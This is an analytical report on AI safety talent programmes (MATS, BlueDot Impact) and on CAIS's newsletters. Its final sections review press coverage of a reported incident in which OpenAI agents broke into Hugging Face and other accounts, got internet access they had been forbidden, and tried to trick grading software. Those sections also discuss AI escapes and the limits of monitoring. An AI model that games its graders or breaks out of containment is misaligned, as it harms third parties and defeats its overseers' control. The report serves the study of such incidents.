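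The account is mostly about the extension phase in 2025, so the job in Berkeley may differ somewhat. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* separates the two roles more sharply. Mentor and participant meet by default for 30 minutes a week, half the time MATS now tells applicants to expect, and discuss only the research.

Unlike an Apart fellow, a MATS fellow has a regular expert supervisor as well as a research manager, which is a large part of what the extra money buys.

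### The extension

Near the end of the programme, fellows can apply for 6 to 12 more months of funding. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and on a double-blind review of the research plan and the final presentation. Fellows who continue have more freedom and can work from Berkeley, London or elsewhere, although MATS runs the extension of the autumn 2026 programme mainly from London.

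In its announcement for autumn 2026, MATS wrote that over 80% of fellows receive an extension. In August it wrote that more than 80% of those who apply for one get it, which is a weaker claim because some fellows leave for jobs or degrees without applying. The clearest figure is for the summer 2025 cohort, in which 75 of 98 fellows continued, according to MATS.

For most fellows, MATS is closer to a temporary research job than to a course. In January 2026, MATS estimated that extensions made up about 60% of all the time that fellows spend with it. This fits the other figures, because if three-quarters of a cohort stay for six months after the 12-week programme, extensions average between 19 and 20 weeks per fellow, or just over 60% of the total. If those fellows stayed for a year instead, the share would be about three-quarters.

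### From one small programme to three a year

MATS began in 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and became independent by summer 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site. Its first four programmes together produced roughly 160 alumni. The fifth, in winter 2023–24, had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. By summer 2026 a single cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

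MATS ran two programmes a year, in summer and winter, until it added a third in autumn 2026. The new programme was shorter, at ten weeks, and ran from 28 September to 4 December. Kidd had announced the plan while raising money for 2026, along with a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. Three cohorts of 120 would make 360 fellows a year, up from about 200 in 2025.

The autumn programme also introduced two tracks. The founding and field-building track is for people who want to start new AI safety projects, and follows from Kidd's argument that the field undervalues founders. The biosecurity track aims to prevent AI from contributing to a biological catastrophe, though some of its projects involve little or no work on AI systems. In one stream, fellows study how to stockpile protective equipment and build shelters against engineered pathogens, and in another they model which pandemic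 measures are worth the money.

### What one fellow costs

In autumn 2026 MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month for ten weeks. Opportunities for Youth's *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), a listing for applicants, gives these as lump sums of $12,500 and $20,000, or exactly two and a half months at those rates. MATS seems to count four weeks as a month, because its offer for the 12-week winter programme works out the same way. Ten weeks is 2.3 calendar months, which would make the total about $30,000 instead of $32,500. The table uses the lump sums and the extension rates of $7,680 and $8,000 a month.

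| Part of the fellowship | Stipend | Computing budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-week programme | $12,500 | $20,000 | $32,500 |
| Six-month extension | $46,080 | $48,000 | $94,080 |
| Twelve-month extension | $92,160 | $96,000 | $188,160 |

A fellow who stays for six more months therefore costs up to about $127,000, and one who stays for another year costs up to about $221,000. If three-quarters of the cohort continue, the average cost per person admitted is between $103,000 and $174,000, depending on how long they stay.

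Only the stipend is certain to be spent. A fellow who trains models may use the whole computing budget, while one who writes about export controls may use hardly any of it. Direct support for a ten-week fellow could therefore cost from $12,500 to $32,500.

These sums leave out housing, food, travel, offices and staff. Kidd said in his appeal that each additional fellow cost $40,800. For the 12-week summer 2026 programme, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. If Kidd's figure was for that offer, it left $13,800 for everything else. Kidd's figure is a marginal cost, so it probably excludes most of the staff and offices that MATS would need anyway. It can't include a typical extension either, because six months of the extension stipend alone would exceed it.

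Research managers are well paid but add little to the cost of each fellow. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) advertises salaries of $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London. An hour and a half a week per fellow for ten weeks is 15 hours, which costs about $1,100 at the middle of the Berkeley range. Even if the manager's other duties tripled that cost, it would be far below the stipend.

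From January 2027 the stipend rises to $6,400 a month, and fellows in technical streams can use up to $16,000 of computing power a month. Together these come to as much as $67,200 for a 12-week fellowship, compared with $27,000 in summer 2026, and nearly all of the increase is for computing.

### What mentors gain

MATS doesn't pay its mentors. Kidd has called the mentors, rather than the fellows, its main client because strong mentors are much rarer than strong applicants.

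Mentors get a good deal of work for their time. A mentor who gives one hour a week for ten weeks spends 10 hours on a fellow who works for 400, on a subject the mentor chose or agreed to. MATS finds and tests applicants, then houses and pays the fellows and deals with their problems. In the Anthropic stream, the project usually leads to a paper on which the fellow is first author or joint first author. Mentors also see how a fellow works before the mentor's employer makes an offer. According to the Anthropic stream's description, its fellows often end up at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Some mentors presumably want more people to work on problems they think are urgent.

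Mentors seem to like the arrangement. Those in the winter 2023–24 programme rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10 on average. A year later, prospective mentors asked for almost three times as many fellows as MATS could admit.

The benefit to donors is less clear. They pay for research that lab employees have largely chosen, and for a long work trial that the labs would otherwise have to run themselves. This could still be a good use of money if the labs' safety teams do valuable work and can't expand quickly enough without help. But the arrangement gives people at the labs a lot of influence over what newcomers study and who gets in. Kidd has said that MATS can't make mentors work with fellows they don't want.

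It may also have changed the kind of person MATS selects. One critic complained that half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival, and that the early cohorts had contributed more to the field. Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He said that coding scores and mentors' ratings had gone up, but agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could run experiments, and cared less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He considers this an improvement. His evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because coding scores measure the skill that the critic thought MATS was overvaluing.

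### The published results

MATS updates its totals with almost every call for applications:

| | September 2025 | January 2026 | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows or alumni | 450+ | 500+ | 527 | 631 |
| Papers or publications | 115+ | 160+ | 200+ | 215+ |
| Citations | 5,200+ | 7,800+ | 12,300+ | 17,000+ |
| Working in AI safety | 80% of pre-2025 alumni | about 80% of alumni | 80% of pre-2025 alumni | 75% of pre-2026 alumni |
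| Co-founders | 10% of pre-2025 alumni | about 10% of alumni | 10% | 10% |

Of the people who finished MATS before 2025, 80% now work on AI safety or security, including at AI companies, non-profits and governments. In September 2025, MATS said that more than 200 of these alumni were at organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, but did not say how many were at each.

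The share of alumni still in the field fell to 75% when MATS added the people who finished in 2025. About 446 people had been through MATS by the end of that year, and perhaps 180 of them finished in 2025. If 80% of the earlier alumni were still in the field, only about two-thirds of the 2025 group were. This calculation is rough, and some of the earlier alumni may have left the field instead. Recent fellows have also had less time to find a job, so their share could still rise.

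The higher figure has some outside support. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Christopher Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted, and he calls the result directional. He also estimated that 4.5% of the alumni worked at frontier labs but not on teams explicitly devoted to safety.

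The 10% co-founded an AI safety "start-up" that is still active. MATS uses "start-up" for non-profits as well as companies, and in some announcements it refers more broadly to organisations or research teams. Apollo Research is the best-known example. Another is Timaeus, which studies how a model's abilities and behaviour develop during training.

MATS has a strong publication record. It reports an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of its publications, more than a quarter of the total, have at least 59 citations each. But mentors designed many of the projects behind these papers, and a mentor at Anthropic, for example, might have found someone else to do the work.

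### What alumni said in 2024

MATS's most detailed evidence about its own contribution comes from a survey of alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS reports that 72 people (46%) replied.

Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds the two figures to get 78%, but they are different outcomes. Some independent researchers had stable grants, while others had none and were looking for work. One respondent had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found relying on short-term grants too stressful to continue.

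The response rate was low, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if all of the roughly 85 alumni who did not reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are usually quicker to respond to such surveys.

MATS also asked respondents what difference it had made, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it (the match with the other 78% is a coincidence). "Possibly" is a weak answer, since someone who saw a one-in-five chance could honestly have chosen it. When asked about speed, 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the publication much better. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which has no peer review.

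When asked about jobs, 49% said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them something to show an employer, and 8% said it had not helped.

Among alumni, 82% rated their peers as either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. The mentors who helped least had little time or little experience. The stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% of alumni would have come without one. A programme with no stipends would have lost at least some of the other 70%.

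Some of the answers were critical. One person said they would have become a better engineer by staying in an ordinary machine learning job. Another said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was for the better. A third came away feeling out of place in the field. MATS deserves credit for publishing these answers, and for a correction about alumni who work on making AI more capable. The correction named three, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a model. Only one of the three had replied in time to be included in the statistics.

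The first four programmes were also much less selective than the current ones and offered less computing power. A survey of the 2025 fellows could have better or worse results. Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on a new analysis.

### Whether fellows would have succeeded anyway

As with Apart, successful participants might have done just as well without MATS, and this doubt is stronger for MATS because it is so selective. An applicant who beats more than 20 others for a place with an Anthropic researcher would probably have a promising career anyway, so the 80% and 10% figures don't show how much MATS added.

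Kidd has replied that many of the people MATS rejects are skilled researchers or engineers who can't find anything better. He thinks that without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails. The organisations that might employ them, he says, would still struggle to grow, even with more money. He adds that if the strongest applicants had a better option, such as a job at METR, they would presumably take it.

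The last point shows that fellows prefer MATS to their other options, but not by how much. For example, a physicist may turn down a postdoctoral position for MATS and reach Anthropic at 29 instead of 30. Kidd largely accepts this. He says the main goal is to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that MATS doesn't need to be the only reason someone gets hired. On this view, a fair test of MATS is how many months it saves and whether those months are worth more than $100,000 a fellow. The money also pays for the research fellows do during the programme, so even a fellow whose career didn't change may have produced something useful.

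The evidence that MATS has a large effect comes mainly from a few founders' accounts. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research almost certainly would not exist without MATS. Timaeus's founders said that MATS probably brought their research agenda forward by more than a year. Founders know how their organisations began, so their accounts deserve some weight, though Hobbhahn is now a MATS mentor and therefore not neutral. After the summer 2023 programme, MATS staff thought it plausible that between one and five fellows accounted for most of a cohort's impact. If so, the proportion of fellows who find jobs matters much less than whether MATS caused one more organisation like Apollo to exist.

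Clay asked for help in finding out what proportion of fellows would have entered AI safety without their fellowship, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work* reports no sign that anyone has tried. When critics suggested admitting some of the best applicants by lottery and following everyone for a few years, Kidd objected that this would waste scarce mentors' time, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months to appear when the world may have only a few years before very powerful AI. These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to comparing past applicants just above and just below the cut-off, which would take none of the mentors' time. Apart could make the same comparison.

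## BlueDot Impact: a training organisation that became a funder

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses for people who are new to AI safety. It started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, and by late November 2026 it had trained more than 10,000 people, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us* page. That is about 16 times the number of MATS alumni, but a BlueDot course takes days of a person's time, while a MATS fellowship takes months. In 2026 BlueDot also became a large grantmaker. It now pays some people to leave their jobs for AI safety and others to start organisations.

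### The courses

Most people begin with AGI Strategy, an overview of where AI is heading and what could make it safer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) Participants can then take courses on technical safety, the governance of frontier AI, or biosecurity. BlueDot Impact says each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks.

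Participants do the reading and exercises on their own, then discuss them online in groups that BlueDot Impact arranges around their availability. In 2022 BlueDot struggled to find enough discussion leaders and sent last-minute messages to its contacts. By 2024 it was recruiting Teaching Fellows, who worked at least half-time and led 5 to 10 courses each. Candidates had to lead a mock discussion before BlueDot accepted them. BlueDot also automated most of the administration. Running the 2022 course took one person three months of full-time work, while a course in 2024 took about a fifth of one person's time.

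Many participants don't finish their course. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, up from 36% on the previous course. If BlueDot's total of 10,000 includes everyone who enrolled, the number who completed a course is probably much lower.

### What graduates do next

The most detailed evidence is about the alignment course BlueDot's founders ran in 2022. For *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), BlueDot Impact looked up all 342 people offered a place, using LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts, and surveyed alumni. It estimated that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they received their offer, and that 123 (36%) were doing so roughly full-time by 2024.

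BlueDot attributes only part of the increase of 105 people to the course. Of these, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot says it helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

The course cost about £440 a student, or £150,000 in total. If 15 of the 20 would otherwise have stayed out of the field, BlueDot spent about £10,000 for each person it added. This is very cheap compared with MATS, though the figure leaves out whatever universities, fellowships and other funders later spent on the same people.

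There are several reasons to doubt the estimate of 20. BlueDot's staff were judging their own course. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so some people with no interest in AI safety at the start of that year would probably have become interested by 2024 without the course. BlueDot also kept poor attendance records in 2022, and some of the 123 may have attended few sessions. Following up the roughly 108 rejected applicants would give a better idea of the course's effect, as it would for Apart and MATS.

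BlueDot now claims that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It doesn't define the phrase or explain where the number comes from. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, more than twice McAleese's estimate for the entire field in 2025. But in describing its technical course, BlueDot says that hundreds of its alumni now work on making AI go well. Both figures could be right if far fewer than 10,000 people graduated, or if the 25% applies only to recent courses or includes jobs outside AI safety.

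### From project money to $200,000 grants

BlueDot Impact's first grants were for coursework. Its *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* offered small sums to participants who couldn't afford the computing power for their final projects. BlueDot later reported making 77 rapid grants worth just over $50,000 in total, or about $650 each, mostly to course participants and facilitators. It considered the programme a success and expanded it.

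By 1 November 2026, BlueDot listed $9.15 million across 1,276 grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to the field's funders. Only 27 of those grants, worth about $12,000 together, were from before 2026. The average was about $7,200, but this is not a typical grant, because BlueDot makes a great many small grants and a few large ones. The totals for each programme in late November, from BlueDot Impact's *Grants* page, show the difference:

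| Programme | Size of grant | Time to decide | Awarded so far | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | up to $20,000 | about 5 days | $4.3 million, 1,359 grants | $3,200 |
| Career transition | $20,000–$200,000 | about 2 weeks | $5.3 million, 84 grants | $63,000 |
| Media | $20,000–$200,000 | about 4 weeks | $803,000, 11 grants | $73,000 |
| Seed | $20,000–$200,000 | about 4 weeks | $1.5 million, 19 grants | $79,000 |

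Applying for a rapid grant takes about 15 minutes. The money can pay for computing power, living costs, travel or a venue. The recipient sends BlueDot a short report within 60 days of finishing.

A career-transition grant pays someone to work full-time on getting into AI safety or biosecurity, and the recipient can't have another job at the same time. The application takes 45 minutes. BlueDot may then ask for a reference or an outside expert's opinion, and it interviews selected applicants. Recipients send weekly updates and have regular check-ins, where they and BlueDot can decide to change or narrow the plan. If they find a full-time job, they return the unspent money.

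Seed grants pay for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organisation. Media grants are for journalists and others who cover the risks from AI and biology.

Manifund's count seems to have covered only the rapid and career-transition grants. If so, BlueDot made 167 more of these grants in the next three weeks, or nearly eight a day. Three of its staff had job titles that mentioned grants at the time.

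### Taking over Coefficient Giving's programme

Coefficient Giving used to run a programme for people changing career. From May 2026 BlueDot helped evaluate the applications, but Coefficient made the final decisions. On 4 September the programme moved to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it, according to Manifund. Coefficient now sends these applicants to BlueDot.

Applicants get faster decisions as a result. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* gave a target of six weeks. But BlueDot's rules exclude some of the people Coefficient would consider:

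- Coefficient paid for master's degrees and PhDs. BlueDot generally doesn't, because it thinks that for most people a degree is not the most direct route into the field.
- Coefficient had no rule against part-time study. One of the four past recipients it profiles used his grant for four months of part-time study and internships.
- Coefficient accepted applicants from any country. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India.

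Alexandra Souly, another of the four, was a software engineer at Microsoft who decided to change career after a BlueDot course. Coefficient paid for her master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and joined the UK AI Security Institute, where she has spent two years testing models. Although BlueDot allows exceptions to its rule on degrees, it could well refuse someone in her position today. BlueDot, Coefficient and the Center could each count her as a success, so the totals of different programmes can't be added together.

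The two funders also set different tests for counterfactual impact. Coefficient wanted to support people who couldn't find enough money elsewhere, and might turn down a promising applicant who could. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* requires only that the money improve the timing, focus, ambition, quality or likelihood of a move into the field, even if the applicant might have made it anyway. This looser test is simpler to judge in two weeks, but it means BlueDot will knowingly fund some people who would have entered the field without a grant. Donors will therefore learn even less about what the grants achieved from the number of recipients who find jobs.

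### Incubator Week

BlueDot Impact's Incubator Week brings pairs of potential co-founders to San Francisco for five days, with all expenses paid. They choose a problem, call experts on it, work out what a new organisation could do, and pitch to BlueDot for up to $200,000, which can arrive within two weeks. Participants can test whether they work well together without quitting their jobs or already having an idea. BlueDot pays $2,000 to anyone who refers a successful applicant, which suggests that it finds good founders harder to find than money.

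Many of the candidates come from the courses. For the first versions of the programme, BlueDot Impact planned to interview the participants in its AGI Strategy course who wrote the best problem statements. It wanted new organisations because more people were interested in AI safety than the existing ones could absorb, much as Hobbhahn had argued in 2023.

BlueDot reports that 50 people have taken part and that they have raised more than $10 million from other funders. Their organisations work on problems such as detecting undeclared computing power, which could help enforce a treaty on AI. The $10 million is encouraging because other funders were willing to risk their money. But BlueDot doesn't say how much of it came from its own main donor or how many organisations shared it, so one or two large grants could account for most of the total.

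### Money and staff

In 2024 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant to BlueDot of about $5 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The next year it recommended a general support grant of $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz that provides most of Coefficient's money. In September 2026 BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said it had raised $71 million in total. The two grants make up 43% of that, but Coefficient's share is higher because it also supported BlueDot in 2023 and paid for the transfer of the career programme.

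The three-year grant averages about $8.5 million a year. BlueDot gave away more than that in the first eleven months of 2026, not counting what it spent on courses and staff, so it must be spending the grant early or relying on newer funding.

In October 2026 Erwan said that BlueDot had grown from 6 to 20 people in six months and would reach about 50 in another year. BlueDot has moved its headquarters to San Francisco and is building a campus there for more than 200 people. From February 2027 the campus will host an eight-week fellowship for people who have decided to work on AI safety and want to learn the whole field.

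### One organisation at every stage

Suppose BlueDot admits a statistician to its AGI Strategy course, where her group leader hears her argue every week. She then applies to BlueDot for $3,000 of computing power. Course participants are more likely to receive a grant, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* page. If the project goes well, she can ask BlueDot for a year's living costs, or bring a colleague to Incubator Week and pitch for a seed grant. BlueDot may then introduce her to larger funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

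BlueDot may have weeks of an applicant's written work and someone on hand who has taught her, whereas most grantmakers have only a form, a CV and perhaps an interview. It can also start with a small grant. If a $3,000 grant achieves nothing, BlueDot loses little money, and a long review could have cost almost as much. If the applicant does well, BlueDot has better evidence for deciding on a larger grant than any application could provide. An answer in two weeks may also determine whether someone with rent to pay can leave her job.

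The arrangement seems to have drawn little public criticism so far. It is only a few months old, and people who might want a grant from BlueDot have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

The most obvious problem is that a mistake at one stage can affect later ones. If the statistician's group leader wrongly thinks she is confused, she may lose the small grant and then have no project to show when she applies for a large one. BlueDot also teaches people how to think about the risks from AI and later judges their thinking, so it may favour applicants who reason the way the course does. Some people who disagree with the course's priorities may be mistaken, but others may have criticisms the field needs to hear.

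BlueDot reduces this risk by accepting applications from people who have never taken its courses and encouraging unusual proposals. But rejected applicants have fewer alternatives than they did a year ago. Coefficient has closed its programme for career changers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which also made grants to individuals, has closed too, though a smaller fund has replaced it. A would-be founder who applies to MATS instead may still find Erwan among the mentors who choose the fellows.

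The larger funders aren't a fully independent check either. Coefficient pays for much of BlueDot's work and may then hear from BlueDot which new organisations are worth supporting. If Coefficient lost confidence in BlueDot or changed its priorities, newcomers could lose the free courses, the grants and the most likely source of later funding at about the same time.

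## The Center for AI Safety: newsletters for the public and computing power for academics

Newsletters help a research field by selecting, summarising and ranking work that few people have time to read. In one week of January 2026, The Guardrail, a weekly digest of AI safety research, reviewed 664 papers and recommended ten. Spending ten minutes on each paper would take about 110 hours. A newsletter can save thousands of readers that time, but they depend on the editor's judgement about what matters.

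The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, publishes two newsletters. It also campaigns for AI safety and lends computing power to academics. One researcher produced the best-known early newsletter in the field.

### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah was a PhD student at Berkeley when he started the Alignment Newsletter. He sent the first issue to himself and one test recipient on 9 April 2018. In each weekly issue, he summarised new papers and posts, then usually gave his opinion under a separate label. He kept all the summaries in a public spreadsheet, where a newcomer could look up several years of work on a topic.

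A year later, Shah (2019) wrote in *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* that he had 889 subscribers and two other writers, and that he was best known for the newsletter. By 2021 he had 2,443 subscribers, according to his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), but the share who opened a typical issue had fallen from just over 50% to 39%, and the share who clicked on a link from 10–15% to 4%. If these are shares of all subscribers, the number who opened an issue roughly doubled, from about 450 to 950, while the number who clicked on a link stayed at around 100. Most readers therefore relied on the summary alone, which saved them time but meant that few would have noticed a mistake in it.

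The newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers by March 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*. The last audio episode in MyPodcastData's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* listing is number 173, from July 2022. Shah doesn't seem to have announced that the newsletter was ending or given a reason. He had asked for contributors but still wrote most of it himself, and he now had a research job at DeepMind, so he may have run out of time.

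### Two newsletters for two audiences

A newsletter run by an organisation is less fragile than Shah's because the organisation can replace an editor who leaves. Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety after finishing his PhD at Berkeley, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. The centre became widely known in May 2023 for a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The centre's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* describes its work as safety research, building the field and advocating for safety standards.

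The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* is for general readers and requires no technical background. The archive lists twelve issues between mid-June and late November 2026, about two weeks apart. Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote all of them, two with Alice Blair. Most issues have two or three main stories and a list of shorter items. They mostly cover news and politics, such as the US midterm elections, a White House accord with AI companies, and new models. There is also an audio version.

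Hendrycks also writes the ML Safety Newsletter for machine-learning researchers, and the Center for AI Safety recommends it for "highly technical safety news". Its format is closer to Shah's, with summaries of papers and links to them. One issue, *Prophet Arena*, covers a study of attacks on AI agents. The study found that models' weaknesses had little to do with their size, so building larger models was unlikely to remove those weaknesses. A researcher choosing a topic could use that result without reading the whole paper.

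The centre doesn't seem to publish subscriber numbers or costs for either newsletter. Both are free, so donations presumably pay for them. Some evidence suggests that people use the AI Safety Newsletter as a digest. Two days after issue 78 came out, University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026) recommended the issue to readers of a website on AI law, because the events it covered raised questions about who is liable for harm done by escaped AI agents.

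### Issue 78 and the attack on Hugging Face

The main story in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, published on 4 August 2026, was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the month before. Hiscott and Hendrycks could draw on a first account by OpenAI (2026), which the company published on 21 July and updated a week later. OpenAI then gave many more details on 26 August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The newsletter differs from these accounts on several points:

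| | Issue 78 | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | "not yet publicly available" | research prototype, never intended for release | same |
| Safeguards | removed | fewer refusals, no production filters | reduced |
| Time before OpenAI realised | several days | no figure | 11 days after agents regained internet access on 8 July, with earlier access from 26 May |
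| Other targets | "hacked other companies" and compromised a customer's data | four accounts on four other services | also an application run by another company's customer |
| Purpose | to steal test answers | same | most agents already had the answers and were trying to satisfy the grading software |

Most of the differences are small, and they don't all make the incident look worse. "Not yet" suggests that OpenAI planned to release the model, although the company had denied this a week earlier. "Hacked other companies" is stronger than OpenAI's July update supports, because getting into someone's account on a service is different from breaking into the company that runs it. But "several days" was an understatement. Hiscott and Hendrycks could not have known about the events in May, which OpenAI described only after the issue came out.

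They also wrote that the models were trying to cheat. Six days earlier, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have considered it cheating. Later evidence fits the newsletter's wording better, since OpenAI published logs in which some agents described the attack in their reasoning as possibly unauthorised.

The more important difference is in the agents' purpose. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* still said that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI then reported that most of them already had the answers, but expected the grading software to check how they had found them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research that also found efforts to trick the grader. In *AISN #80*, on 1 September, Hiscott and Hendrycks gave the new explanation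 but didn't tell readers that it replaced the one in the previous two issues.

The mistake was probably careless. An AI system that studies how to fool its examiner is more worrying than one that copies the answers, so the correction would have helped the centre's case.

More seriously, Hiscott and Hendrycks called the METR and Redwood inquiry independent in Issue 80 without mentioning that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. This limit excluded the agents' first unintended internet access in May and the outage they caused at OpenAI on 4 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) had reported the limit six days before Issue 80.

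### From reporting to argument

After describing the incident, Hiscott and Hendrycks argue in issue 78 that computer security will probably take years to become strong enough to contain AI reliably. They say AI capabilities are improving much faster, so there may be many more escapes "unless AI development is deliberately slowed down". They give no source or estimate for how long better security would take. The issue presents these claims in the same format as the facts before them and introduces them with an equally confident sentence.

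The argument may be right, but the incident doesn't prove it. OpenAI reported in August that an internal team had noticed some of the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who dealt with the outage in July did not know how significant this was. Better communication within the company might have prevented the attack without slowing development much.

On the other hand, OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its own models and still failed. Its first response included stricter controls that slowed its research. By late August it was calling the incident a "warning shot" and talking about pacing capabilities when necessary. The company had moved closer to the newsletter's position, though it did not say that a general slowdown was the only solution.

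The issue's second story compares two open letters. More than 50 companies had signed one in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had signed the other, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. Hiscott and Hendrycks respond to the first letter by arguing that open-weight models help attackers more than defenders. They mention that competition makes pacing difficult, which the second letter's signatories acknowledge, but they don't discuss whether a slowdown would be a good idea.

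They also leave out that Hugging Face, the victim of the attack in the main story, used an open-weight model to investigate it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company first tried frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. One case doesn't settle whether such models help attackers more than defenders overall, but readers needed to know about it to judge the first letter's argument.

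The third story, about protests against data centres, ends with the suggestion that public opposition could lead to support for other measures to control the pace of AI. All three main stories therefore raise the possibility of slowing AI down.

The selection of shorter items also favours the centre's own work. Of the 60 such items in issues 78 to 80, ten are articles from AI Frontiers, the centre's commentary platform, and one is a dashboard the centre made. Hendrycks co-wrote one of the articles. Each issue ends with a note that AI Frontiers belongs to the centre. The lists do include opposing views, such as an article by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, against the idea that AI is too dangerous to distribute widely.

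### A digest from a campaigning organisation

The centre is open about wanting to change public opinion. In May 2025 it appointed John Sherman to lead campaigns using emotional video advertisements, social media influencers and local groups, according to its *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. In February 2026 it advertised for a newsletter editor in its *AI Safety Newsletter #68*, saying the job would help "shape how the world understands this fast-moving field".

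The centre campaigns, but its newsletter can still be accurate. Issue 78 got the main facts right, including who was responsible for the attack and that Anthropic had found similar failures. In issue 80, Hiscott and Hendrycks also gave both sides of a dispute about whether it makes sense to describe AI agents in human terms. The bigger risk is selective coverage, because readers who check every claim still won't notice what was left out. The newsletter is therefore a good way to find out what has happened, but a poor way to decide whether AI development should slow down.

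There may be another conflict of interest. Hendrycks became safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023. Issue 78 mentions a lawsuit by the company, now called SpaceXAI, against California's AI transparency rules, but does not mention his connection to the company. He may no longer be an adviser, but a sentence would have clarified whether he was.

Import AI has a more obvious conflict of interest, because its author, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) covered another incident involving agents that appeared to come from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. The agents had left about 18,000 posts on a German message board while working on a task. Clark called this less severe than earlier incidents, but still worrying. He has a commercial reason to draw attention to a rival's failures, and policies to slow or monitor AI research would affect his own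 company.

But Clark makes it easier to tell his opinions from his reporting. In *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), he first summarised a set of policy ideas for managing AI systems that help to build their successors. He then argued, under the heading "Why this matters", that having fewer options would lead to worse outcomes. The AI Safety Newsletter could do the same with almost no extra work. Labelling opinions separately wouldn't remove the bias in what an editor selects, but it would help readers who want only the facts.

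Independent commentators have fewer institutional interests, though they can be just as opinionated. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, rejected the idea that OpenAI could rely in the long term on monitoring to catch its models' escape attempts, and compared repeated fixes for individual problems to sitting on a time bomb. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is closer to a digest. Two days after OpenAI spoke about the incident at a security conference, he turned the talk into a timeline and recommended that readers watch the video.

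None of these writers could see OpenAI's records, so they relied heavily on what the company chose to disclose. Someone who reads several newsletters may therefore get the same company's account from all of them.

### Free computing power for academics

The centre's computing cluster serves a much smaller group than its newsletters. University researchers can pay to send questions to a commercial chatbot, but they usually can't examine or change what happens inside it. They need a model they can run themselves to do that, and large models require more computing power than most academics can afford.

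A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns during training) takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. The cluster's chips, Nvidia A100s, have 80 gigabytes each, so two are needed just to hold the model. Retraining all of it with a standard method takes roughly eight times as much memory, or at least 14 chips. A professor with one or two good chips could study small models, but might not know whether the results applied to larger ones.

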